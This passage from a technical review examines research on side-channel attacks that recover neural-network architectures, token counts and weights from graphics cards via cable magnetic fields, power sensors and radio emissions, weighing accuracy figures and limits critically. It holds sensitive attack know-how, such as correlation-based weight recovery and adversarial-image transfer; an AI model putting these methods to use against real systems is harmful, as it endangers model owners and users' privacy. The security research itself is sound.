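The overall figures are better than most of the individual ones because convolutions make up three quarters of the readings on the Titan V, and short steps were much harder to identify. The method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 test networks. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed an average of about 12 corrections per 100 steps, so the 24 with errors must have averaged about 31.

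Estimates of a convolution's settings were 96% to 97% accurate over 1,804 layers. These figures are for individual estimates, so they don't show how many errors the consistency stage removes. That stage guarantees a network that can run, but the network may still differ from the original.

Accuracy also depends on the graphics card. When the researchers trained on five cards and tested on a sixth, accuracy was 87% to 94% for three versions of the GTX 1080, which were closely related to cards in the training data, but only 61% for the older GTX 960. Adding recordings from the GTX 960 to the training data raised its accuracy to 96.5%. The researchers used the same software versions throughout and warn that an update could change the signal.

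### Using the reconstructed networks

The cable's magnetic field doesn't reveal the network's weights, so an attacker has to train the reconstructed network from scratch. Maia and colleagues did this for seven well-known networks on each of four cards, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For six of the networks, the reconstruction's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. The reconstructions of the seventh, AlexNet, scored more than three points higher than the original on every card, which suggests that they differed from it in some way. Similar accuracy is only weak evidence of a correct reconstruction, since quite different designs can score about 90% on these images.

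The researchers also used the copies to attack the originals. They altered images slightly until a copy mislabelled them, then checked whether the same images fooled the original. This worked 84% to 99% of the time against ResNets and 55% to 77% of the time against VGG networks and AlexNet. Copies built with full knowledge of the architecture did about as well, at 92% to 98% against ResNets and 60% to 74% against the others. The attack can work much less often when the copy's architecture is poorly chosen. For example, images made to fool AlexNet fooled ResNet-18 only 10% of the time.

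But to fool a network, an attacker may only need to know roughly what kind it is. Images made with ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 97% of the time, and images made with ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 more often than images made with another VGG-16 did. A full reconstruction is more useful to someone who wants to copy a design. The method also worked on four uncommon networks for handwritten digits that were not in its training data, with success rates of 80% to 99.9%.

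### The sensor has to be almost touching the cable

The main limit is distance. A power cable carries current both to the graphics card and back, so the two magnetic fields largely cancel further away. According to Maia and colleagues, the signal falls with the square of the distance, so moving the sensor from 5 millimetres to 5 centimetres would leave a hundredth of it. This rapid decline helps the attacker when a computer has several graphics cards, because cables more than 7 millimetres apart did not interfere with each other.

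The attacker therefore has to get inside the computer, or at least reach the cable. This is plausible for a customer who runs a company's network on their own servers when the company wants to keep its design secret, but much less plausible for an outsider. Xiao and colleagues later used the cable method as the baseline for ModelSpy, their attack from metres away.

The method also assumes that the layers follow one another in a simple chain. In a network with complicated branches, it can identify the steps but not how they connect. When the network processes only one image at a time, the steps are too short for the signal to settle.

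### Power and temperature readings instead of a sensor

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the power and temperature sensors built into NVIDIA's cards, so the attacker needs no additional sensor. Ordinary users can read both measurements without administrator rights. The attacker rents part of a card in a data centre while the victim uses another part. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU technology (MIG) divides the card's cores and memory between them, but the power and temperature readings cover the whole card.

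The researchers targeted transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They took seven readings a second, far too few to follow individual layers, so they recorded two minutes of continuous work. Larger models drew more power and heated the card faster. A classifier trained on such recordings identified the model.

They first tested nine of their own transformers on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre card. The models had 6 to 48 layers in each half of the network and 8 to 32 attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. The classifier always got the number of heads right. It also got the number of layers right, except among the four models with 16 heads, where it was 96.25% accurate.

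In a test on eight published language models from four families, the classifier named the correct family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. Four of the eight belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would be right half the time. With another program running on the card, the average was 89.25%. For eight image-recognition transformers, the average was 84.75%.

Within the T5 family, Chaudhuri and colleagues report 100% accuracy in identifying the number of attention heads. The classifier only had to tell apart four known models, which also differ in overall size, so the result doesn't show that it could count the heads of an unfamiliar model. Every recording started with the card at 28°C, whereas a shared card would often be warm from other people's work.

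One experiment seemed to show a transformer's internal structure. During a single translation on a laptop graphics card, power rose in steps, which the researchers attribute to the growing length of the text. The sensor may account for part of this pattern. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's readings are typically averages and change only about ten times a second, which would make a sudden rise look gradual.

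### The same current, but different access

A graphics card's supply voltage is nearly constant, so its power readings and the magnetic field around its cable both follow the current. The magnetic sensor took readings about 6,700 times as often as in *Energon*, fast enough to separate the steps of a single pass through a network, so an attacker can reconstruct a design they have never seen. Slower power readings are better suited to matching a model against a list of known models.

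An attacker using the magnetic sensor needs physical access to the machine but doesn't have to run software on it, while one using the power readings needs an account on the same card but can be anywhere in the world. Arefin and Serwadda's HDMI and USB device, which could identify a neural network's family, falls in between because an attacker can plant it without opening the computer.

The owner of a machine can also block software readings much more easily than they can block a magnetic field. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that customers should disable the readings for security-sensitive uses, including MIG. In an experiment in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user with an ordinary account on the host machine could still read the total power of an NVIDIA A100 while the victim's model ran inside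 a MIG partition.

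## Recovering a network's architecture from metres away and through walls

A sensor touching a power cable gets a clean signal, but someone has to put it inside the computer. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the sensor with an antenna 2 metres away. The antenna picked up a carrier signal that Zhan and colleagues had found on NVIDIA cards locked at one performance level. The carrier's strength follows memory traffic. The attacker doesn't need to lock the card, because running a neural network pushes it to a high level, usually the second highest, and keeps it there. On an RTX 2080, the carrier stood out while a network was running but not while the card was idle.

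### Reading layers by eye

Different types of layer use memory in different ways, and Liang and colleagues learned to recognise the resulting shapes in the signal. A convolution begins with strong oscillations, then forms an arc and ends with a gap. A fully connected layer produces an even band, and batch normalisation produces tall spikes close together. They used these shapes to identify the convolutions and fully connected layers of two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. Pooling layers were too short to see, so they inferred them from the next convolution, which took about half as long because the pooling had shrunk the image.

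Spread-spectrum clocking distributed the signal over several megahertz, so a filter narrow enough to remove the noise also removed useful detail. Liang and colleagues therefore recorded the clock's sweep on a card of their own and reversed it in the victim's trace, which concentrated most of the signal's energy in a band about 0.4 MHz wide. After filtering, they could still recognise the layers through a 16 cm drywall partition.

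They estimated the size of each convolution from its duration. For a fixed input size and kernels three pixels wide, a layer with 32 kernels lasted about 14,200 samples, one with 64 lasted 27,500 and one with 128 lasted 52,800. But a layer with 64 small kernels could take as long as one with 256 larger kernels that moved four pixels at a time, and telling such layers apart requires several recordings.

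Duration doesn't always follow the amount of arithmetic either. Moving a kernel two pixels at a time instead of one cuts the work to about a quarter, but on smaller images it made a 64-kernel layer take more than twice as long, probably because the software switched to another method of computing the convolution. An attacker therefore has to measure durations on a similar card rather than calculate them.

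Liang and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. They give no error rates, and they already knew the designs of the famous networks whose traces they read.

### What ModelSpy receives

Xiao and colleagues set out to do the same job automatically, and for networks the attacker has never seen. In their scenario, someone carries an antenna and a receiver in a backpack past an AI company's office. This person doesn't know the network's family, the size of its inputs or how many inputs it processes at once. Their system, ModelSpy, treats the received signal as a product:

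s(t) = c(t) · m(t)

Here c(t) is the carrier and m(t) is a series of steps that follows the network's memory traffic.

The formula also shows why spread-spectrum clocking widens the signal without hiding it. The sweep splits the clock's emission into many weak lines, as in Zhan and colleagues' recordings, and multiplying the emission by m(t) multiplies each line by m(t). When a burst of memory traffic doubles the emission's strength for three milliseconds, every line doubles for the same period, so the pattern over time is unchanged.

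To check that memory traffic causes the pattern, Xiao and colleagues compared the cleaned emission with a log of the card's memory activity. The emission and the logged activity rose and fell together, apart from small differences that the researchers attribute to computation and control circuits. The source of the carrier is less certain. The memory clocks of all the tested cards ran above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range, but the same pattern appeared throughout the band from 5 to 6 GHz. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the width of the modulated signal. But they also found that the clock's sweep covers only about 10 MHz, and in their formula the effect of each step shrinks in proportion to the distance from the clock's frequency. A signal hundreds of megahertz away should then be very weak, so another carrier may be involved. This uncertainty makes it harder to predict which other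 cards would leak in the same way, though it doesn't undermine the accuracy they measured.

### From a noisy trace to a list of layers

After removing pulses of interference and smoothing the recording, the system keeps 10,000 readings a second, about a fifth as many as Maia and colleagues took at the power cable. ResNet-101, a network with 101 main layers, runs in about a tenth of a second, so there are roughly ten readings for each main layer and the short steps around it.

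Context is important with so few readings, so ModelSpy's first stage is a transformer that compares every part of the trace with every other part. If a group of layers occurs ten times and interference spoils one occurrence, the other nine can help fill the gap. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length, so the system first shortens the trace to a twentieth of its length, which cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 400. It then stretches the result back to full length, and connections that bypass the transformer restore fine detail.

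The next stage uses this result to label every reading with a layer type, such as convolution or max pooling. It then treats consecutive readings with the same label as one layer.

In the last stage, 11 small estimators each predict one kind of layer setting, such as the width of a kernel or the number of attention heads in a transformer. An estimator produces a value for every reading in the layer, and the system keeps the most common one. Xiao and colleagues trained all three stages together, so training adjusted the first stage to reduce errors in both the labels and the settings.

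### Training on memory records

An attacker can't record every possible network in advance, because a network of 100 layers can be arranged in about 10⁷⁰ ways even with only five types of layer. The same layer can also leave different traces, because the software selects from several methods of computing a convolution. The training data therefore has to cover many designs, with each reading labelled with the correct layer.

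Collecting such data by radio is slow because someone has to align each recording with the layers. Attackers can more easily use NVIDIA's profiler on a card they control. This developer tool logs memory reads and writes along with the layer that caused them, and a script can run it on thousands of networks. Because the emission largely follows memory traffic, a system that can identify layers from these logs has already learned most of what it needs to identify them from the emission.

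Xiao and colleagues logged 2,300 network designs and recorded the emissions of another 260. They trained the system on the logs, with artificial noise added, then adjusted it with the emissions. Training on emissions alone gave 92.5% accuracy for layer types and 86.2% for sizes. Starting with the logs raised these figures to 97.6% and 94.2%, removing about two thirds of the errors in layer types. Part of the gain must come from variety, because the system was trained on almost ten times as many designs. Recording the emissions of all 2,560 might have worked as well or better, but it would have taken far more effort.

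### Accuracy at one metre

Xiao and colleagues tested five consumer graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti and 3070, and the newer RTX 4060 and 4060 Ti. On each card they ran 260 networks not in the training data, ten times each, with the antenna a metre from the computer. The traces lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

The training and test networks were variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT, along with random combinations of standard layers. The test networks were therefore new arrangements of parts that had appeared in training. The researchers acknowledge that unusual parts, such as kernels with an even width, would be hard to recover.

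ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of readings with the correct layer type and estimated 94.0% of layer settings correctly. It got at least 89.6% of the settings right for convolutions and transformers, but 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network made up of many very brief operations.

Accuracy per reading gives long layers more weight than short ones. To judge the list of layers itself, Xiao and colleagues used the normalised edit distance:

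distance = fewest corrections needed / number of layers in the true network

A correction inserts, deletes or replaces one layer. Suppose the true network has eight layers: convolution, normalisation, ReLU, max pooling, convolution, normalisation, ReLU and a fully connected layer. A reconstruction omits the second normalisation and has average pooling instead of max pooling. Correcting it takes one insertion and one replacement, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25. A perfect reconstruction scores 0.

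ModelSpy averaged 0.14, or about 14 corrections per 100 layers. Its accuracy per reading was still 97.6% because most of the mistakes involved short layers. The average was 0.046 for variants of AlexNet, 0.079 for VGG and 0.093 for BERT, but 0.15 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ResNet-101, which have more layers and more complicated connections.

Xiao and colleagues also applied Maia and colleagues' power-cable method to the same radio signals, after the same noise removal. Its distance was 0.49, and it labelled 87.1% of readings correctly. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the older method learned only from the recorded emissions, while ModelSpy also learned from memory logs. Without the logs, ModelSpy labelled 92.5% correctly, so about half of its lead in labelling comes from the logs and the rest from its design. On the clean signal from the cable, Maia and colleagues' method had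 needed about 12 corrections per 100 steps. The two studies used different networks, but ModelSpy seems to be about as accurate from a metre away.

Xiao and colleagues trained their reconstructions of four networks on CIFAR-10, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. The gap for ResNet-101 was under 0.4 points, which is surprising because a distance of 0.20 implies at least 20 mistakes in a network of that depth. Maia and colleagues used a separate stage to make mismatched layers fit together, whereas Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they turned an imperfect list of layers into a network that runs. They published their code and recordings as *Artifact for ModelSpy at NDSS'26* (2025), so other researchers can at least check the layer labels and sizes.

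### Distance, walls and Wi-Fi

Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions on an RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 unfamiliar networks for each.

| Condition | Correct layer types | Correct layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
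| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | not stated |

Between 5 and 7 metres, a radio wave's amplitude falls by only 29%, but the accuracy for layer types falls by half, to 42.3%. The system evidently tolerates noise up to a point and then fails abruptly. In Maia and colleagues' recordings, about three quarters of the readings came from convolutions. If the proportion was similar here, always answering "convolution" would be more accurate than the system at 7 metres.

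Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres. Their press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, gives that range just before the 97.6% accuracy, which applies at 1 metre. A preliminary test with a larger, dish-shaped antenna worked from more than 10 metres, but they give no accuracy for it.

The walls made little difference, but there is no reported test of a wall combined with a long distance. In Zhan and colleagues' measurements, a concrete wall weakened the signal as much as moving the antenna 1.6 to 2.7 times as far away. An antenna 1 metre away behind such a wall would therefore receive the same signal as one less than 3 metres away in the open, well within ModelSpy's range. At 5 metres, the equivalent distance would be 8 metres or more. Concrete also tends to absorb more at the higher frequencies ModelSpy uses.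 An attack from just behind a concrete wall is therefore plausible, but an attack from 5 metres away through the same wall probably needs a better antenna.

The interference test used an access point on the Wi-Fi channel nearest to ModelSpy's band, with a steady download running. It disrupted the attack substantially at 1 metre but very little at 2 metres. Ordinary office Wi-Fi therefore does little to prevent the attack, although Xiao and colleagues think the result suggests that deliberate jamming could work.

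### Other cards, other software and smaller batches

Accuracy also depends on how closely the attacker's equipment matches the victim's. A system trained on one RTX 30-series card and tested on another labelled 91.6% of readings correctly on average, compared with 85.5% for the two 40-series cards. When the training and test cards came from different generations, the average was 70.5%, and the worst pairing scored 60.3%. An attacker therefore needs to know at least the generation of the victim's card. The card's memory clock may reveal this, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

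Xiao and colleagues do not report testing their method on a second card of the same model. Maia and colleagues' power-cable method worked well on a second card, but small differences between cards could matter more when the signal is already noisy.

Changing the software had a similar effect to changing generations. After training on networks that ran in PyTorch, an AI software library, the system was only 66.9% accurate on networks that ran in TensorFlow, another such library. After training on both, it was 97.5% accurate for PyTorch and 95.0% for TensorFlow. Some software also merges neighbouring steps into one to save time. Xiao and colleagues added merged layers to the list of layer types and found only a small loss of accuracy.

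The lack of small workloads is a more serious gap in the tests. Every network processed at least 64 images at once, about as many as the power-cable method needed. Cameras in a self-driving car, one of the paper's main examples, deliver only a few images at a time. Liang and colleagues could still recognise layers when an RTX 2080 processed a single image 96 pixels wide, but not when it processed three images 28 pixels wide. ModelSpy might therefore work on single large images, though probably less accurately.

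### What a stolen architecture is worth

Like Maia and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues used copies of a network to make altered images that might fool the original. They altered the images by the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

x is the original image, L is the copy's error and ∇L measures how that error changes with each pixel. The method makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error, and ε (0.03 in this test) limits the change.

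The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10. The Vision Transformer is a transformer that classifies images.

| Victim | Copy with the true architecture | Copy with ModelSpy's architecture | "Ensemble" | Best wrong architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47% | 44% | 17% | 17% (VGG) |
| VGG | 49% | 49% | 31% | 40% (ResNet-101) |
| ResNet-34 | 68% | 64% | 42% | 60% (ResNet-101) |
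| ResNet-101 | 58% | 56% | 41% | 56% (ResNet-34) |
| Vision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 24% | 20% (AlexNet or VGG) |

ModelSpy's copies succeeded 54% of the time on average, against 31% for the ensemble that was Xiao and colleagues' main comparison. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object, the averages were 59% and 39%.

All ten ensemble figures equal the average of the figures for the five single architectures, apart from rounding, so they seem to show what an attacker would achieve by picking one of the five at random. In an ensemble attack, the attacker normally searches for changes that fool several copies at once, which tends to work better than relying on one. ModelSpy clearly beats a random pick, but the test doesn't establish that it beats a well-made ensemble.

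The benefit also varies widely between victim networks. A copy from the same family with a very different number of layers did almost as well as ModelSpy's against a ResNet, but every copy with the wrong architecture did badly against AlexNet and the Vision Transformer. As in Maia and colleagues' tests, knowing the network's family is often enough for this attack, and a much cruder measurement might reveal the family.

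Training the copy is easy with a public dataset like CIFAR-10 but harder if the original network was trained on private data. Xiao and colleagues also expect a stolen architecture to help attackers find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data, but they didn't test this.

### Does it extend to large language models?

Xiao and colleagues write that ModelSpy "can also naturally extend" to language models such as ChatGPT and Llama, but the only language model they measured is BERT. BERT is built from transformer layers, but it normally processes a whole text in one pass and doesn't write answers. This resembles the prefill phase of a newer language model. In decode, the card has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory for every token and does little arithmetic with each weight. Memory traffic may then stay close to its maximum throughout, which would leave less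 contrast between layers.

For the other models, the paper shows only two plots of the emission and reports no reconstruction or accuracy figures. One plot is labelled "ChatGPT", but ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the researchers can't have run it on their graphics card. They presumably used a freely available model of a similar type, which they don't name. The other plot is labelled "Llama", without a version or size. Both traces rise and fall regularly, as one would expect from repeated layers. This is a reason to attempt a reconstruction, but it doesn't show that one would succeed. Horvath and colleagues have since explored leakage from a language model with an antenna up to a metre away, which is still well short of ModelSpy's range.

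Model size is a further obstacle. The largest card in the tests has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 8 billion 16-bit weights. Bigger models run on several cards, often with different layers on each, so no single card emits the whole pattern. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the cards' signals, but leave this to future work. Some systems also split each layer between cards, which then all emit at once. The largest models run in data centres, where an outsider can't easily get within 6 metres of the right machine.

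The architecture of a large language model may also be less of a secret than that of a custom image-recognition network. Most language models repeat one kind of block many times, so a few numbers describe much of the design, and an attacker can estimate some of them over the internet. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this using only the probability of each generated token and the model's response time. Across 32 open models, its estimates of the length of the hidden state were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, estimates of the number of layers and the total number of weights were off by about 53%. The method is expensive because it needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights.

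In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) used only the timing of tokens to infer a model's architecture. In tests on Llama models, their ten best guesses included a nearly correct combination of layer count, hidden-state length and number of attention heads more than 90% of the time. An antenna would be more useful against a model that outsiders can't query, such as one a company runs only for its own staff, or against a design that departs from the usual repeated block.

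## Counting a language model's tokens and probing its weights on a graphics card

The architecture of many language models is public, so an eavesdropper may care more about how someone is using a model, or about its private weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues looked for both in the emissions of an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They placed an antenna 25 or 100 centimetres from the chip and tuned to the card's core clock frequency. They could count the tokens by eye in the signal. The weights also affected the signal, but far more faintly.

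### One pass for every token

Generating each token takes one pass through the network, which appears as a separate block in the trace. Horvath and colleagues show recordings of answers one to five tokens long, and each recording has as many blocks as the answer has tokens.

The first block is always longer than the others, as in the trace that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded from a Raspberry Pi. Horvath and colleagues suggest that caching may partly explain this. The first block also contains the prefill phase, so an observer who knows the model and the hardware could estimate the prompt's length from it.

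Larger batches make the passes longer, though not in proportion to the number of inputs. The card fetches the weights from memory only once per pass, so extra inputs add little time until the arithmetic circuits are busy. Horvath and colleagues add that the relationship depends on the software and the card, so an attacker would have to measure it on similar equipment. A larger model or a longer text also lengthens a pass, so an attacker can't infer a larger batch from a longer pass alone.

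These results are plots without error rates, and real answers often run to hundreds of tokens. An observer can still estimate the count without finding every boundary, because the passes after the first take roughly equal time. If each lasts 20 milliseconds, six seconds of decoding produces about 300 tokens. *PAGE404* (2026) used this relationship in an attack that uses software instead of an antenna. For 20 prompts to Google's Gemma 3 1B, the attack's estimates of the number of tokens processed were off by 4.6 tokens on average.

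The length of an answer can hint at its content. *Time Will Tell* (2024) points out that a translation needs different numbers of tokens in different languages, so the count is a clue to the language. When a model classifies a text and explains its decision, some classes also tend to get longer explanations. In one of the paper's examples, the count helps an observer infer whether the model judged a text positive or negative. This works best for applications with a few possible outcomes, since an observer who counts 300 tokens in an ordinary conversation learns almost nothing about its subject.

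Counting tokens is easiest when a card serves one person. The *PAGE404* estimates assume a batch size of one, and Horvath and colleagues used batches in which every answer had the same length. Commercial servers usually add new requests to the batch as others finish. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the power a card draws on such a server closely follows the number of active requests, and the card often processes one user's prompt while generating tokens for others. An eavesdropper could still see how busy the server was, but would find it hard to tell where an individual answer began and ended.

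### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Horvath and colleagues read weights using correlation analysis, which they had already applied to graphics processors. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small NVIDIA Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones. The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

The method takes advantage of the way a processor adds up a long sum. It can't multiply all the inputs by their weights in one step, so it keeps a running total in a register and adds to it:

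sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

Here sⱼ₋₁ is the total so far, xⱼ the next input and wⱼ the next weight. If the attacker knows the total and the input, only the weight is unknown. For each possible weight, they calculate the new total and count how many bits of the register would flip. They then check which weight's predictions best match the recorded signal.

Suppose the running total is 4, or 00100 in binary, and the attacker records the signal for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the first input changes the total to 7, or 00111, and two bits flip. If the weight is 2, the total becomes 6, or 00110, and one bit flips. The table shows the predicted flips for three candidate weights beside invented signal readings.

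| Input | Signal | Flips if weight is 2 | Flips if weight is 3 | Flips if weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with signal | | −0.06 | 0.99 | −0.37 |

The correlation is 1 when the predictions and the signal rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The weight is therefore almost certainly 3. The attacker can then calculate the new total and move on to the next weight.

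On a real chip, thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment, so even the correct weight produces only a small correlation. Wrong guesses also produce small correlations by chance, typically about 1/√n for n traces. With 10,000 traces this is 0.01, which would hide a true correlation of the same size. With 300,000 traces it falls to about 0.002, and a true correlation of 0.01 stands out.

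In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues removed the boards' heatsinks and held a probe close to the electronics. They knew the network's architecture and inputs, and used an identical board to find out when each weight affected the signal. On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. These were 16-bit numbers, and some needed up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. Its weights were 8-bit numbers and needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

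Processing 16 images at once instead of one had little effect on the attack, and 500,000 traces were enough. The larger batch used 14 times as many threads (parallel copies of the same small program), but a small processor can run only a limited number at once. The rest run later, which lengthens the recording without adding much noise to any one part of it.

### Adding up a warp and combining moments

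The *BarraCUDA* attack targeted the processor's general-purpose arithmetic units, but language models rely heavily on Tensor Cores, specialised circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. Tensor Cores do many multiplications at once, which makes each one harder to pick out. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues improved the method in two ways to address this problem.

The first improvement is a better prediction. NVIDIA's processors run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which usually carry out the same instruction together. In *BarraCUDA*, each prediction covered the result of one thread and treated the work of all the others as noise. But many results in a warp depend on the same weight. In the network they tested for *Kraken*, each Tensor Core instruction multiplied a weight by 16 different inputs. The new method adds up the predicted flips for all 16 results:

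P = flips₁ + flips₂ + … + flips₁₆

If the 16 results contribute equally and independently to the signal, the correlation becomes four times (√16) as strong. The number of traces needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many. The real gain is probably smaller, because the threads don't always finish at exactly the same moment and some contribute more to the signal than others.

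The second improvement uses the fact that a convolution applies the same weight repeatedly to new inputs. Horvath and colleagues added the signal at two or three of these moments and squared the sum, which worked best in their tests. They then compared the result with the sum of the predictions. Cryptographers developed similar "higher-order" attacks to defeat masking, a protection that splits a secret into random parts. Attacking an unprotected network doesn't require combining moments, but doing so extracts more information from each trace.

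Horvath and colleagues tested both improvements on a Jetson Orin Nano, with the probe directly above the chip. They targeted a small two-layer image-recognition network, not a language model. They recovered all 288 weights of its first layer, which has 32 kernels with nine weights each.

Each result depended on four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. To make the task easier, the researchers chose inputs with three of the four values set to zero, so they had to guess only one weight at a time, from 256 possible values. They expect that an attack on all four weights together would need more traces.

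For predictions that cover a whole warp, *Kraken* gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The first figure may describe *BarraCUDA*, which needed that many on average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. In that case, the new method cut the number to a third. If 300,000 is the correct average for *Kraken*, the number did not fall, although the target was harder, with Tensor Cores and a clock running at 920 instead of 625 MHz. Horvath and colleagues also write that the older attack needed "millions of traces", but for 8-bit weights that was true only of the hardest cases.

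In the best example, combining three moments brought a much larger improvement, and the correct value of one weight rose to first place after just over 10,000 traces. The researchers don't give an average for combined moments. They found that the probe's position still mattered most. Each of the chip's eight active multiprocessors, which are groups of cores, leaked some weights, but not necessarily all of them.

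### Testing for weights from a metre away

Before trying to recover weights from the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues tested whether a single weight affected the signal. They compared traces in which one of Llama 3.2 1B's about 1.24 billion weights stayed fixed with traces in which it varied randomly, and found a difference after 300,000 traces. Every input in the batch was the same, so the card repeated the same calculations 32 or 128 times, which made the difference easier to detect. A server handling different requests would probably produce a weaker effect.

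When the test used a batch of 128, monitoring software showed the core clock rising from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz during the pass. The weight still leaked at 2,565 MHz, but there was almost no signal at 2,865 MHz. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock was jumping between the two frequencies. An attacker therefore can't rely on the reported clock speed alone to find the leak.

For the main test, the researchers put the antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, with glass in between. They chose one weight from each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another. Each result the Tensor Cores wrote to a register depended on eight weights. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of these and had to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values.

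The attack used 4,000 inputs and recorded 500 traces for each, or 2 million in total. Averaging the 500 traces for an input reduces random noise by a factor of about 22. The attack then ranked the 5,106 candidate values for each weight by how well their predictions matched the signal. It identified the query weight exactly, but four wrong values ranked above the correct one for the key weight, and 11 did for the value weight.

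Random guessing would place the correct value near rank 2,550 on average, so the emissions contain information about the weights. But the paper presents these three weights as examples and doesn't give a success rate for a larger set, so the correct values for other weights may have ranked much lower.

The figure of 5,106 is also slightly doubtful. Horvath and colleagues write that the weights in this layer lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, ignoring their sign. That range contains 8,520 values in the model's 16-bit format, while the range from 10⁻⁶ to 1 contains exactly 5,106. Searching 8,520 values would take only a little longer, provided the seven other weights are known.

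The signal was stronger close up. With the antenna 25 centimetres away and no glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million had at 100 centimetres through glass. Because both the distance and the glass changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

### How far this is from copying a model

An attacker who wants a working copy needs to recover far more than three weights, and to narrow each one down further than the top 12 candidates. If each weight has 12 plausible values, ten weights have about 62 billion possible combinations. Some errors may be harmless, since the copies in *CSI NN* worked almost as well as the originals despite small errors. But this depends on whether the wrong values are close to the right ones, which can't be determined from a rank alone.

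Computing time is another obstacle. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing to recover one 8-bit weight, after recording and aligning the traces. At that rate, recovering the 1.24 billion weights of Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest language models in common use, would take about 11,800 years on one computer, or more than a year on 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can search for one weight at a time. In the test from a metre away, this was possible only because the researchers supplied the other seven weights. An attacker who knew none of the eight would face 2¹²⁸ combinations of 16-bit values, far too many to try.

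Horvath and colleagues propose a shortcut. They split the sum in the register into the product that contains the target weight and the total of the seven other products:

s = w₈ · x₈ + (w₁ · x₁ + … + w₇ · x₇)

If the part in brackets stays the same in every trace, the attacker can treat it as a single unknown 32-bit number. Combined with the 5,106 possible values for the target, this gives about 2 × 10¹³ combinations, or 44 bits. A computer that tests a million combinations a second would need about eight months for each weight. If the attacker already knew the seven other weights, the same computer would need five milliseconds.

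The shortcut has a more basic problem with language models. To keep the part in brackets the same, the attacker has to change one input while holding seven others constant. But a user of a language model can only choose tokens, and each token in Llama 3.2 1B has its own fixed list of 2,048 numbers, so choosing another token changes all of them at once. The researchers mention laser equipment that could force values inside the chip to stay constant, but doubt this would be practical. Otherwise, an attacker would have to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and it is unclear exactly how these circuits add up their results.

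Horvath and colleagues argue that someone with enough computing power could complete a 44-bit search, but they describe their attack from a distance as a proof of concept and write that "exploiting it is not yet practical". Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies this kind of attack at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of language models. He recommends that researchers look for coarser information, such as the signs of the weights or how many of them are zero. An attacker could start from this information to train a copy that behaves like the original.

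*Kraken* gives an example of such coarse information. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights as small whole numbers, a process called quantisation. They usually choose the scale so that the largest weight in each block gets the highest or lowest available number. An attacker who knows the method therefore knows, before taking any measurements, that each block contains one of these two numbers. But they don't know which weight has it, and the other weights in the block could have almost any value.

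### Stealing only the fine-tuning

Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need the whole model. Many companies start with a freely available language model and adapt it to their own task by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique leaves a matrix W of the original model unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

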